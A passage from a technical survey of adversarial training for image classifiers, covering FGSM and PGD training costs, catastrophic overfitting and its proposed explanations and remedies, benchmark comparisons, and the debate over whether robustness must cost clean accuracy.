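| PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 1 | 8 |

By this count, PGD training takes eight times as much computation as ordinary training, but the real ratio depends on what else the computer has to do. When Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned all the weights of their Swin transformer for 40 epochs, ordinary training took 2.26 hours and PGD-7 training took 13.50, or six times as long. When they updated only the final layer, ordinary training took 0.71 hours and PGD-7 training took 11.98, or almost 17 times as long. Updating one layer takes little computation, but every attack step still needs a backward pass through the whole network to reach the input.

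### From 2014 to 2020

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced training on FGSM examples in 2014. Kurakin and colleagues applied it to ImageNet and produced networks that resisted one-step attacks but not iterative ones. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples instead, and most researchers came to consider single-step training weaker.

Interest in FGSM training returned in 2020, when Wong, Rice and Kolter showed that it could produce networks that also withstood PGD if the FGSM step started from a random point in the box (recounted in Teymourian, Moslemi et al., *SORA*, 2026). They also identified the sudden failure now called catastrophic overfitting, which much of the later work on single-step training tries to prevent.

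### Catastrophic overfitting, batch by batch

Pan examined the collapse closely by training a network with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saving its weights every 100 batches. An epoch had about 383 batches. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three training runs. The table compares the last healthy save with the next one:

| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
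| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine similarity of the FGSM and PGD-10 directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A similarity of 0.82 means that the two attacks move roughly 9% of the input values in opposite directions, assuming the perturbations lie at the corners of the box. A similarity of zero means that they move about half of the values in opposite directions, as two unrelated attacks would.

Clean accuracy rises because FGSM no longer produces harmful perturbations. The network is in effect training on clean images, even though every batch is still perturbed. Accuracy under FGSM also rises, so nothing in the training loop reveals a problem. Weak iterative attacks such as PGD-3 also fail to detect the collapse. This gradient masking appears within a few minutes of training.

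Saving the weights once per epoch shows only that PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images drops from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next. With saves every 25 batches, Pan found that the drop takes about 75 batches. There was also an earlier warning, as the similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy collapsed.

About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image. The healthy network tended to have only a small margin between the correct class and the runner-up on these images. A second training run reproduced much of the order in which the images failed, with a Spearman correlation of 0.48.

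### The weight-drift account

Why doesn't training correct the damage? Pan's answer is that the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss. To test this, Pan compared the current weights w with a running average w̄, which the training procedure updates after every batch:

w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w

The network with the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout the collapse. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, making new FGSM examples at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the whole path. On the paths that ended in collapsed networks, PGD-10 accuracy fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value.

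Training moves the weights against the gradient of the training loss. If v is a direction in which that loss is flat, the update along v is close to zero, because

movement along v = −(learning rate) · (slope of the training loss along v)

Training therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the robust ones. Small random movements away from them, caused by using a different batch at each step, can accumulate.

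This explains well why a collapsed network doesn't recover under FGSM training, but it is less convincing on why the average survives. Pan argues that random drift cancels out in an average, but the average of a random walk also drifts, only more slowly. The average may survive partly because it lags behind the current weights, since the weights from the latest 100 batches make up only about 5% of it. On CIFAR-10, the averaged network also collapsed in 4 of 11 collapsed runs from an earlier set of experiments, between 6 and 24 epochs after the current weights did. On CIFAR-100, it collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check.

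### Resetting the weights

Pan's remedy follows from the comparison of the two sets of weights. After each epoch, it measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than eight points below the best so far, it replaces the current weights with the running average and continues training.

The size of the accuracy drop that triggers a reset matters. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, and in the first epoch of every collapse it fell at least 9.6. In one run, a threshold of eight points caught the collapse immediately and led to 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of ten, the same run was reset one epoch later, to an average that the collapse had already partly damaged, and ended at 7.94%. Resetting at a fixed epoch just before the known collapse gave 49.99%, so most of the benefit comes from the reset itself.

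These results come from a stronger single-step method than plain FGSM training. It also penalizes differences between the network's scores on clean and perturbed images. Without resets, two of its four runs collapsed, and the average accuracy under AutoAttack was 29.1%. With resets, none of the four collapsed, and the average was 50.45%. Pan calculates that, with only four runs, this result is compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

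The reset does not fix plain FGSM training, which reached only 38.34% with it. Pan attributes this to a persistent drift that eventually shifts the average too. That weakens the account somewhat, because it assumes random drift, and Pan measured the flat direction in plain FGSM training, where the drift is not random. The flatness is a solid finding, but something else must move the weights in the harmful direction.

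### Rival explanations

Several other accounts from 2025 and 2026 address what that push might be.

**Abnormal adversarial examples** are perturbed images with a lower loss than the clean originals, like the point FGSM reaches on the curve 3d − 4d². Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, links them to a feedback loop. A slight distortion in the decision boundary makes FGSM produce a few abnormal examples, training on those increases the distortion, and the next batches contain more of them. Suppressing abnormal examples prevented the collapse. Lin also describes "pseudo-robust shortcuts", ways for a network to classify the training perturbations correctly without becoming robust.

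Teymourian and colleagues found a related pattern, which they call epsilon overfitting. They varied the FGSM step size on a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. The network had learned to handle perturbations of nearly the training size, but smaller ones in the same direction could still fool it.

However, abnormal examples may be more a symptom of the collapse than its first cause. In one of Teymourian and colleagues' runs, the gradients before and after the perturbation began to diverge around batch 3,775, and accuracy under FGSM visibly separated from accuracy under PGD around batch 3,825. The share of abnormal examples changed later than the gradients did. Pan's measurements also show the attack directions diverging before accuracy falls. A feedback loop could still make the collapse much faster once it has begun.

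**Trigger overfitting.** In a backdoor attack, someone plants a pattern in the training images so that the network learns to associate it with a label. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that FGSM plants such a pattern by accident, because the perturbations for a class share a faint component that the network learns to use to identify the class. This resembles label leaking.

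To test the idea, they tracked the average perturbation for each class and added a penalty when new perturbations came too close to it. They used FGSM with a random start at 16/255. Without the penalty, the final network had 0% accuracy under both PGD-10 and AutoAttack. With it, accuracy was 33.99% under PGD-10 and 14.76% under AutoAttack. They also found that perturbations within a class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, which fits the idea less well because a shared trigger might be expected to make them more alike.

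Zhao and colleagues also found unusually large weights in collapsed networks and prevented the collapse by penalising large weights. They suspect that these weights carry the trigger. Pan's results suggest that the change is spread more widely across the network. Restoring the 20% of weight groups that had changed most raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% in the healthy network. The two experiments used different budgets and versions of FGSM training, so each description could be right for its own experiment.

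**Concentrated gradients.** Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, start from the fact that FGSM ignores the sizes of the gradient entries. They measure how many of the n entries matter with a participation ratio:

PR₁ = (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)² / (g₁² + … + gₙ²)

If all 3,072 gradient entries for a CIFAR image have the same size, PR₁ is 3,072. If 307 have the same size and the rest are zero, it is 307. If the rest are instead tiny but nonzero, the cosine similarity between the gradient and its sign vector is close to √(307/3,072), or about 0.32. FGSM then moves in a very different direction from the gradient, and most of its perturbation goes to values that hardly affect the loss.

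PR₁ dropped sharply as networks collapsed. So did the entropy gap, which compares two averages of how the gradient is spread over the inputs:

entropy gap = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log ρᵢ + Σᵢ ρᵢ log ρᵢ, where ρᵢ = |gᵢ| / (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)

The gap is zero when all entries have the same size, so a fall in the gap alone would not indicate concentration, and the participation ratio is clearer evidence of it.

Mehouachi and Jabari's remedy makes the step depend partly on the size of each gradient entry:

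δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

Here ‖g‖_q is (|g₁|^q + … + |gₙ|^q)^(1/q). The formula gives FGSM when q = 1 and a perturbation proportional to the gradient when q = 2. The method chooses q separately for each image and raises it when the gradient is concentrated. This usually helps, but with one setting, training on CIFAR-100 still collapsed late in the run.

Each explanation comes with a remedy that works in its own experiments. But noise, penalties on predictions, penalties on weights and smaller steps can all prevent the collapse, so one remedy's success doesn't show that its explanation is right. The explanations also overlap. A curved loss can produce abnormal examples and a misleading gradient, while the flat direction in weight space explains why training doesn't repair either. The order in which the changes appear is better evidence, and so far it favours growing curvature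 in the loss as the earliest visible change.

### The main remedies

FGSM with a random start first adds uniform noise between −ε and +ε to every input value, then takes an FGSM step of 1.25ε and clips the total change to between −ε and +ε. If the gradient is positive and the noise is −0.8ε, the total change is +0.45ε. If the noise is +0.3ε, the total change is clipped to +ε. On average, 62.5% of the values change by the full ε and the rest by between 0.25ε and ε, so training doesn't fit the network to one fixed perturbation size.

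N-FGSM draws the noise from a wider range, for example −2ε to +2ε, and doesn't clip the result to the box, so some training images lie outside the perturbation budget. The test still uses the ordinary box.

Mehouachi and Jabari compared these methods with their own on a wide CIFAR-10 network. The figures are accuracies under AutoAttack, with the same budget for training and testing:

| Budget ε | Plain FGSM | Random start | N-FGSM | Their adaptive method |
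|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 61.58% | 54.85% | 59.81% | 62.12% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 35.77% | 41.65% | 42.43% |
| 12/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 30.17% | 32.13% |
| 16/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 22.50% | 25.89% |

At 4/255, plain FGSM training works without a remedy and does better than FGSM training with a random start. With the random start, training still collapses, but at a larger budget. The random start is unreliable even at 8/255, where another set of runs in the same paper, with the same network design, ended at 0% accuracy under PGD-50.

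**Gradient alignment.** FGSM works well if the gradient points in much the same direction throughout the box. GradAlign encourages this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = 1 − cos( gradient at x, gradient at x + η )

where η is random noise within the budget. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way. The disadvantage is cost, because training has to compute additional gradients and adjust the weights to align them. The method can also fail at larger budgets. In Zhao and colleagues' three runs at 16/255, every GradAlign network collapsed by the end of training.

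**Adaptive steps.** SORA shortens the FGSM step when the loss curves sharply. Let r be the slope of the loss at the end of a step, in the direction of the step, divided by the slope at the start. On a straight line r is 1. On a parabola the slope falls evenly, so a step of size α that gives a ratio of r puts the peak at

best step = α / (1 − r)

On the curve 3d − 4d², a step of 0.25 from d = 0 lowers the slope from 3 to 1. The formula gives 0.25 / (1 − 1/3) = 0.375, which is where the curve peaks.

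Teymourian and colleagues replace α with a fixed 0.02 and limit the step to 2ε. At ε = 8/255, the limit applies when r is above about 0.68. Each input value then gets a random step between zero and the calculated size, which adds variety. SORA gets the second slope by extending the backward pass of the weight update by one layer and uses it for the next batch, so it needs no extra passes.

A fix for FGSM training that works on CIFAR-10 may fail on other images. SORA used its maximum step almost throughout training on CIFAR-10, but it kept adjusting the step on PathMNIST, a set of medical images. It reached 35.54% accuracy there under AutoAttack, against 1.90% for N-FGSM and 0.42% for plain FGSM training. No setting tried for the other methods worked well on PathMNIST without lowering accuracy elsewhere.

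### The FastAT Benchmark

Papers on single-step training often use different networks, training lengths and data, so their headline figures are hard to compare. Pan and Yao reimplemented 21 methods in one codebase and kept these conditions the same:

- One network design per image set, a ResNet-18 for both CIFAR sets and a closely related network for Tiny-ImageNet.
- 100 epochs with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size and image augmentation.
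- No training data beyond the original set.
- Three runs per method with different random seeds.
- The same rule for choosing the final network, which is the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images.

They also used label smoothing, which trains the network towards less than full confidence in the correct class. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and training time on CIFAR-10:

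| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 1,941 s |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 5,612 s |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64% | 26.20% | 18.74% | 1,824 s |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 2,647 s |
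| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 2,605 s |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 2,937 s |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 7,027 s |

FGSM-PGI starts from perturbations accumulated earlier in training. Both FGSM-PGI and LIET penalise differences between the network's outputs at the starting point and the adversarial point, and NuAT penalises similar differences across a whole batch. FGSM-RS-CS combines a random start with a constraint that keeps convergence smooth.

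In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, fourteen single-step methods beat PGD training without weight averaging, but none beats PGD training with it. PGD training with averaging is the fairer comparison, because they say they applied averaging to every method. They also list PGD training without averaging, so that row seems to be an exception. Much of the apparent advantage of single-step training over PGD would then come from averaging.

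Even so, LIET comes within half a point of PGD training with averaging on CIFAR-10 in 37% of the time, and the two are level on Tiny-ImageNet. GradAlign takes 80% as long as PGD training with averaging and is 2.5 points less accurate under AutoAttack.

An average over three runs can hide a collapse in one of them. ELLE, which encourages the loss to be locally linear, has a mean of 32.46% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.27, which fits two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%. A method chosen on CIFAR-10 results alone could also perform poorly on other datasets. NuAT has the highest single-step accuracy on CIFAR-10 but the lowest accuracy of all 21 methods on CIFAR-100, and it does worse than plain FGSM training on Tiny-ImageNet.

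Pan's method with weight resets has since improved on these single-step results under the same protocol, reaching 50.45% on CIFAR-10, 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet. This matches PGD training with averaging on CIFAR-10 and slightly exceeds it on the other two datasets. A run takes 1.05 hours, compared with about two for PGD training. The resets were needed only on CIFAR-10, so the gains on the two harder datasets come from the training loss.

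### Why plain FGSM training scores 37% or 0%

The FastAT Benchmark reports 37.28% robust accuracy for plain FGSM training under AutoAttack at 8/255, while Mehouachi and Jabari report 0.00%. Both tested on CIFAR-10 and averaged three runs. The results most likely differ because they tested different versions of the network.

A collapsed network usually has low accuracy under PGD-10, so Pan and Yao's selection rule tends to pick one from before the collapse. The candidates also include networks with averaged weights, which can stay robust for many epochs longer. Pan therefore says that weight averaging rescued the benchmark's FGSM result.

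Mehouachi and Jabari do not say how they selected the checkpoint that scored 0.00%. They probably used the one from the end of training, after the collapse. Their higher clean accuracy, 84.89% compared with 69.17% in the benchmark, supports this, because collapsed networks typically gain clean accuracy. But their network was also wider and trained for 30 epochs instead of 100, which may explain part of the difference.

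Zhao and colleagues show how much the choice can matter within a single experiment. They trained with FGSM and a random start at 16/255 and tested two versions of the network:

| Version | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best PGD-10 accuracy | 54.69% | 34.31% | 26.01% | 12.63% |
| End of training | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Both the 37% and the 0% are correct. A developer can salvage 37% by monitoring the run with PGD, while FGSM training without this monitoring produces 0%. Monitoring adds fairly little computation. Running PGD-10 on 1,000 images takes 10,000 gradient computations per epoch, about a tenth of the 98,000 that FGSM training on 49,000 images already needs.

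Selection limits the damage, but the chosen network has still had fewer useful epochs of training. At 37%, it remains 13 points behind PGD training with averaging. Selection can also miss a collapse, as it did in some of Pan's runs.

### Fine-tuning a network that is already robust

Plain FGSM does much better when training starts from a robust network. Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned their adversarially pre-trained Swin transformer on several image datasets, with either FGSM or PGD-7. On average, robust accuracy was 0.39 points lower with FGSM than with PGD-7 at 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255, but FGSM took about a quarter of the training time.

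The usual remedies, GradAlign and a random start, did not improve on plain FGSM's robust accuracy in this setting. At 8/255 on Caltech256, plain FGSM and GradAlign both averaged 53.68% across four ways of fine-tuning, while FGSM with a random start averaged 53.28%. GradAlign took 51% longer than plain FGSM.

Catastrophic overfitting can return at larger budgets. When Zhao and Bagchi updated all the weights, it began to appear at 12/255, and at 16/255 the FGSM network was ten points less robust than the PGD one. When they updated only the final layer, training remained stable up to 32/255. They suggest that updating fewer weights makes the collapsed state harder to reach.

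The Caltech256 results are the highest PGD-10 accuracies reached on the test images during training, which favours unstable methods, and PGD-10 is a weaker test than AutoAttack. Zhao and Bagchi also used a different architecture, a ResNet-50, for the comparison with training from scratch, and its PGD accuracy fell almost to zero at 8/255.

Pre-training alone doesn't seem to be enough. Mehouachi and Jabari report results for a ResNet-50 that was pre-trained on ImageNet, apparently without adversarial examples, and then fine-tuned with FGSM. Its accuracy under PGD-50 was 25.86% at 4/255 but only 0.08% at 6/255. A developer who wants to save compute by using plain FGSM should therefore start from weights that are already robust, and still check the result with a stronger attack.

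## Whether robustness costs clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers a network's clean accuracy. The claim that more accurate networks are less robust is separate, because it describes a pattern across many different networks rather than the effect of changing how a given network is trained.

*Beyond Accuracy* supports the claim that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, but contradicts the claim that more accurate models tend to be less robust. In a matched set of 11 ImageNet models, average clean accuracy was 0.82 with ordinary training and 0.74 with adversarial training, while the share of that accuracy left under FGSM and PGD rose from 0.12 to 0.52. Across all 326 models in the study, however, the more accurate ones tended to keep a larger share of their accuracy under attack.

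Adversarial training can lower a network's clean accuracy even when networks with higher clean accuracy are also more robust. Suppose a hypothetical large network has 80% clean and 20% robust accuracy, and a small one has 70% and 10%. Adversarial training takes the large one to 75% and 45%, and the small one to 65% and 35%. Each network loses five points of clean accuracy, but the large network is better on both measures with or without adversarial training.

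Clean and robust accuracy can rise together in real collections because the networks differ in more than adversarial training. In 25 matched models from *Beyond Accuracy*, starting from weights learned without labels and then fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 0.81 to 0.84 and the share of accuracy kept under attack from 0.16 to 0.24. The correlation of 0.985 between clean and PGD accuracy in NAS-RobBench-201 has a similar cause. All of its designs had the same PGD training, and the good ones did well on both measures.

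The drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training also depends on the perturbation budget. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached 92.2% on clean images. PGD training lowered this by 2.6 points at 2/255, 5.7 points at 4/255 and 12.6 points at 8/255. On MNIST, it did not lower clean accuracy at ε = 0.1 and lowered it by about two points at ε = 0.3.

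### The argument that the cost is inherent

Tsipras and colleagues argue that some of this cost may be unavoidable, and they prove it for an artificial task. The correct label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and d weak features, each of which is η · y plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. With p = 0.95, d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and a budget of ε = 0.06, the argument rests on three premises:

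1. **The strong feature is sometimes wrong.** A classifier that uses only this feature has 95% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is also 95%, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.
2. **The weak features are more accurate together.** Their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.
3. **The attacker can reverse the weak features.** Subtracting 0.06y from each one moves the mean of their average to −0.03y, and the sign is now wrong 99.87% of the time.

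A cleverer combination of the features can't escape the conflict. Let a be a classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is right, and b its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Its clean error is

p · a + (1 − p) · b

After the attack, an input with a correct strong feature looks exactly like a clean input from the other class with a wrong strong feature. The classifier gets it right only as often as it errs on those clean inputs, which is b. By the same reasoning, it gets attacked inputs with a wrong strong feature right at a rate of a. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore

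p · b + (1 − p) · a

If the clean error is at most δ, robust accuracy is at most δ · p/(1 − p), or 19δ when p = 0.95. At that value of p, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. More training data doesn't change this limit, since the bound holds for every classifier.

The bound limits how high clean and robust accuracy can be together on a given task. Networks below that limit can still improve on both, so the positive correlation between the two is not evidence against the bound, although *Beyond Accuracy* presents it that way.

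For a linear model, adversarial training should drop a feature unless c, the average of the label y times the feature, is greater than ε. A positive weight w on the feature adds w · c to the average margin, but the attacker can take away w · ε. In the artificial task, c is 0.9 for the strong feature and 0.03 for each weak one. When Tsipras and colleagues adversarially trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, it gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label was below a certain threshold.

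*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) extends the distinction to real data. It calls a pattern a useful but non-robust feature if it helps predict the label but an attacker can reverse that relationship. Ordinary training uses such patterns because it rewards whatever predicts the label.

### Are the image classes too close together?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, object that real image classes are too far apart for the conflict to be inherent. For each image they found the nearest image of a different class, measured by the largest change in any one input value:

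| Image set | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Twice the usual budget (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

They left out a few duplicate or very noisy images from the last two sets. All of these distances are greater than 2ε, so the boxes around images of different classes don't overlap. Yang and colleagues prove that if two whole classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust up to r. It picks the class with the nearest member. Moving an image by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so the answer stays right.

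The image classes passed the distance test, which rules out one kind of conflict between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the label changes every ε. A perfect classifier has a robust error of 100% there, because every input is within ε of the other class, while a classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 50%. Image classes this close together would have failed the test.

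The test can't rule out the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues describe, because a sample from their artificial task would pass it too. With 10,000 noisy weak features, any two inputs almost certainly differ by more than 1 in at least one feature, well above the 2ε threshold of 0.12. Even so, the proven limit still applies to new inputs from that task. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns everything a class could contain, while their measurements cover a finite set of images. Their result shows that some function labels these images both correctly and robustly, which is weaker than showing that the trade-off isn't intrinsic.

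*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses human vision as evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, and this is perhaps better evidence. But the paper warns that such a classifier may not be learnable from the available data, even if it exists. Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore the fragile patterns that networks use.

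### Data and generalisation

A network can be both accurate and robust on its training images but much less so on new ones, which is the best evidence that much of the loss of clean accuracy comes from training. Yang and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84% of its clean training images and about 93% of them under PGD-10. On test images, the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%.

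Methods that improve generalisation should then raise both clean and robust accuracy, and sometimes they do. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On SVHN it raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy from 91.68% to 93.05% and its PGD-10 accuracy from 54.17% to 57.90%. On CIFAR-10 it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered PGD-10 accuracy.

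More data seems to help more. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, list results from other groups for networks of the same design, tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The extra images came from image generators:

| Generated training images | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million | 800 | 86.94% | 63.58% |
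| 100 million | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.10% |

Both accuracies rise together, though the networks with more data also trained for longer.

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy when there were very few training images, especially on MNIST, and lowered it only as they added more. The two findings look opposite but are compatible if ordinary training benefits most from the early images and adversarial training keeps benefiting after ordinary training has levelled off.

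### When the true probabilities change inside the box

Pang and colleagues locate part of the problem in the training objective. Write p(x) for the true label probabilities at x and q(x) for the model's. Adversarial training in its usual form minimises

R = average over x of [ max over x′ in the box of KL( p(x), q(x′) ) ]

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. This objective asks the model to give the same probabilities everywhere in the box, even where the true ones change.

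Suppose the true probability of "frog" is 0.6 at x and 0.7 at some nearby x′. A model that reports exactly these numbers is as good as a model can be, but R compares its 0.7 with the 0.6 at the centre and charges it a loss of about 0.023. The truth itself is not optimal by this standard. Pang and colleagues' alternative, the self-consistent robust error or SCORE, compares the model with the truth at the same point:

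SCORE = average over x of [ max over x′ in the box of KL( p(x′), q(x′) ) ]

The perfect model now has an error of zero. Nobody knows p(x′) for real images, so SCORE can't be minimised directly, but if a true distance replaces KL in both formulas, the triangle inequality gives

|R − K| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + K

where K is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities inside each box. Lowering R helps at first. Once R falls below K, lowering it further raises the minimum possible SCORE, and the model becomes smoother than the truth.

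Pang and colleagues replace KL divergence with squared error and cap the loss. For a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, these changes modestly raised both clean accuracy (from 82.46% to 82.80%) and accuracy under AutoAttack (from 48.39% to 49.63%).

Their redefinition leaves C and A unchanged if the true class is the same throughout the box, which is the usual assumption for images at 8/255. That assumption is false for Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, where the attack moves most inputs to points at which the other label is more probable. Under SCORE, the classifier would be correct to change its answer at those points. Pang and colleagues also concede that a trade-off remains in practice when training data are limited.

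### Splitting robust error in two

Zhang and colleagues split robust error into natural error (images misclassified when clean) and boundary error (images misclassified only after an allowed change). Since robust error is 1 − A and natural error is 1 − C, boundary error is C − A. Mądry and colleagues' undefended network had 4.8% natural error and 91.7% boundary error under PGD-20. Training with PGD raised natural error by 7.9 points, to 12.7%, and lowered boundary error by 50.2 points, to 41.5%.

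Nothing in this identity forces the two errors to move in opposite directions. But it does suggest giving each its own term in the training loss, which is how Zhang and colleagues arrived at TRADES:

L(f(x), y) + β · [ max over x′ in the box of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's output probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises the largest disagreement between the outputs for the clean and perturbed images, whatever the correct label is. (Zhang and colleagues write the coefficient β as 1/λ.) PGD finds x′, starting with a small random move away from x because the disagreement is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero.

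With β near zero, this is close to ordinary training. With a very large β, the safest output is the same answer for every image, which has no boundary error at all. Zhang and colleagues varied β for a small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.031, about 8/255:

| β | Clean | PGD-20 | Measured boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 51.85% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
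| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

As the parameter increases, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a much larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered clean accuracy by 1.75 points and raised accuracy under PGD by more than 11. Raising it from 3 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 2.10 points and raised accuracy under PGD by less than one. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, raising it from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

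Pang and colleagues found a much flatter curve when they used a million generated images and replaced KL with squared error. Raising β from 2 to 4 lowered clean accuracy from 89.28% to 87.89% and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 60.13% to 61.11%. Raising it further to 6 lowered both.

### The mixed loss of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues had already combined clean and adversarial examples in the original FGSM training. Their loss was a weighted average,

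α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x′, y)

with α = 0.5 and x′ made by FGSM. Both terms compare the network's output with the correct label. In TRADES, only the clean term does. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 everywhere in the box, the mixed loss still pushes it to raise that probability on the perturbed image, while the second term of TRADES has nothing left to correct.

The mixed loss also moves a network along the trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues compared PGD training with a version in which half of each batch was clean, on CIFAR-10:

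| Budget ε | Clean, all adversarial | Clean, half and half | Robust, all adversarial | Robust, half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 90.13% | 69.92% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 88.27% | 57.79% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 84.72% | 41.93% | 37.56% |

At 8/255, mixing gains about five points of clean accuracy and loses a little over four points of robust accuracy.

In Zhang and colleagues' own comparison, TRADES with β = 1 had higher clean and robust accuracy than their version of Kurakin and colleagues' mixed training. TRADES reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 85.25% and 45.89% for mixed training.

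### Images near the decision boundary

Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, argue that adversarial training misclassifies some clean images that ordinary training gets right because it makes the network less confident. It makes the network's outputs change more slowly in every direction, including the directions that separate one class from another. In their experiments, the margins of CIFAR-10 test images clustered closer to zero as the perturbation budget used in training increased, and more images fell just on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

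In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that some training perturbations do little for robustness. They identified training images that the network classified correctly but misclassified under an attack with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Reducing the training perturbation on these images to a tenth of its usual size barely affected final robustness and improved clean accuracy. Doing the same to the other images badly reduced robustness. At least some of the clean accuracy usually lost in adversarial training therefore seems recoverable without giving up much robustness.

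Levi and Kontorovich (2023), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, go further and give adversarial examples their own classes. A CIFAR-10 network then has 20 outputs, such as "frog" and "adversarial frog", and either one counts as "frog" in the final answer. Their network reached 95.01% clean accuracy. They say they aren't trying to match the most robust models, so this result strikes a different balance between clean and robust accuracy and doesn't show that the trade-off has disappeared.

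### How large the gap still is

Bunzel compared the robust models on RobustBench with undefended ones. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points:

| Image set | All robust models with an exact match, against the same design undefended | All robust models, against the best undefended model | Ten most robust models, against the best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
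| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | −7.92 | −12.01 | −5.85 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | −13.96 | −29.47 | −21.21 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | −8.52 | −17.88 | −13.06 |

Comparing a robust model with an undefended model of the same design comes closest to measuring how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. This comparison is imperfect because the undefended figures come from published results with different training recipes, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used extra data. Comparing a robust model with the best undefended model instead measures how much clean accuracy a developer gives up by choosing it over the most accurate model available.

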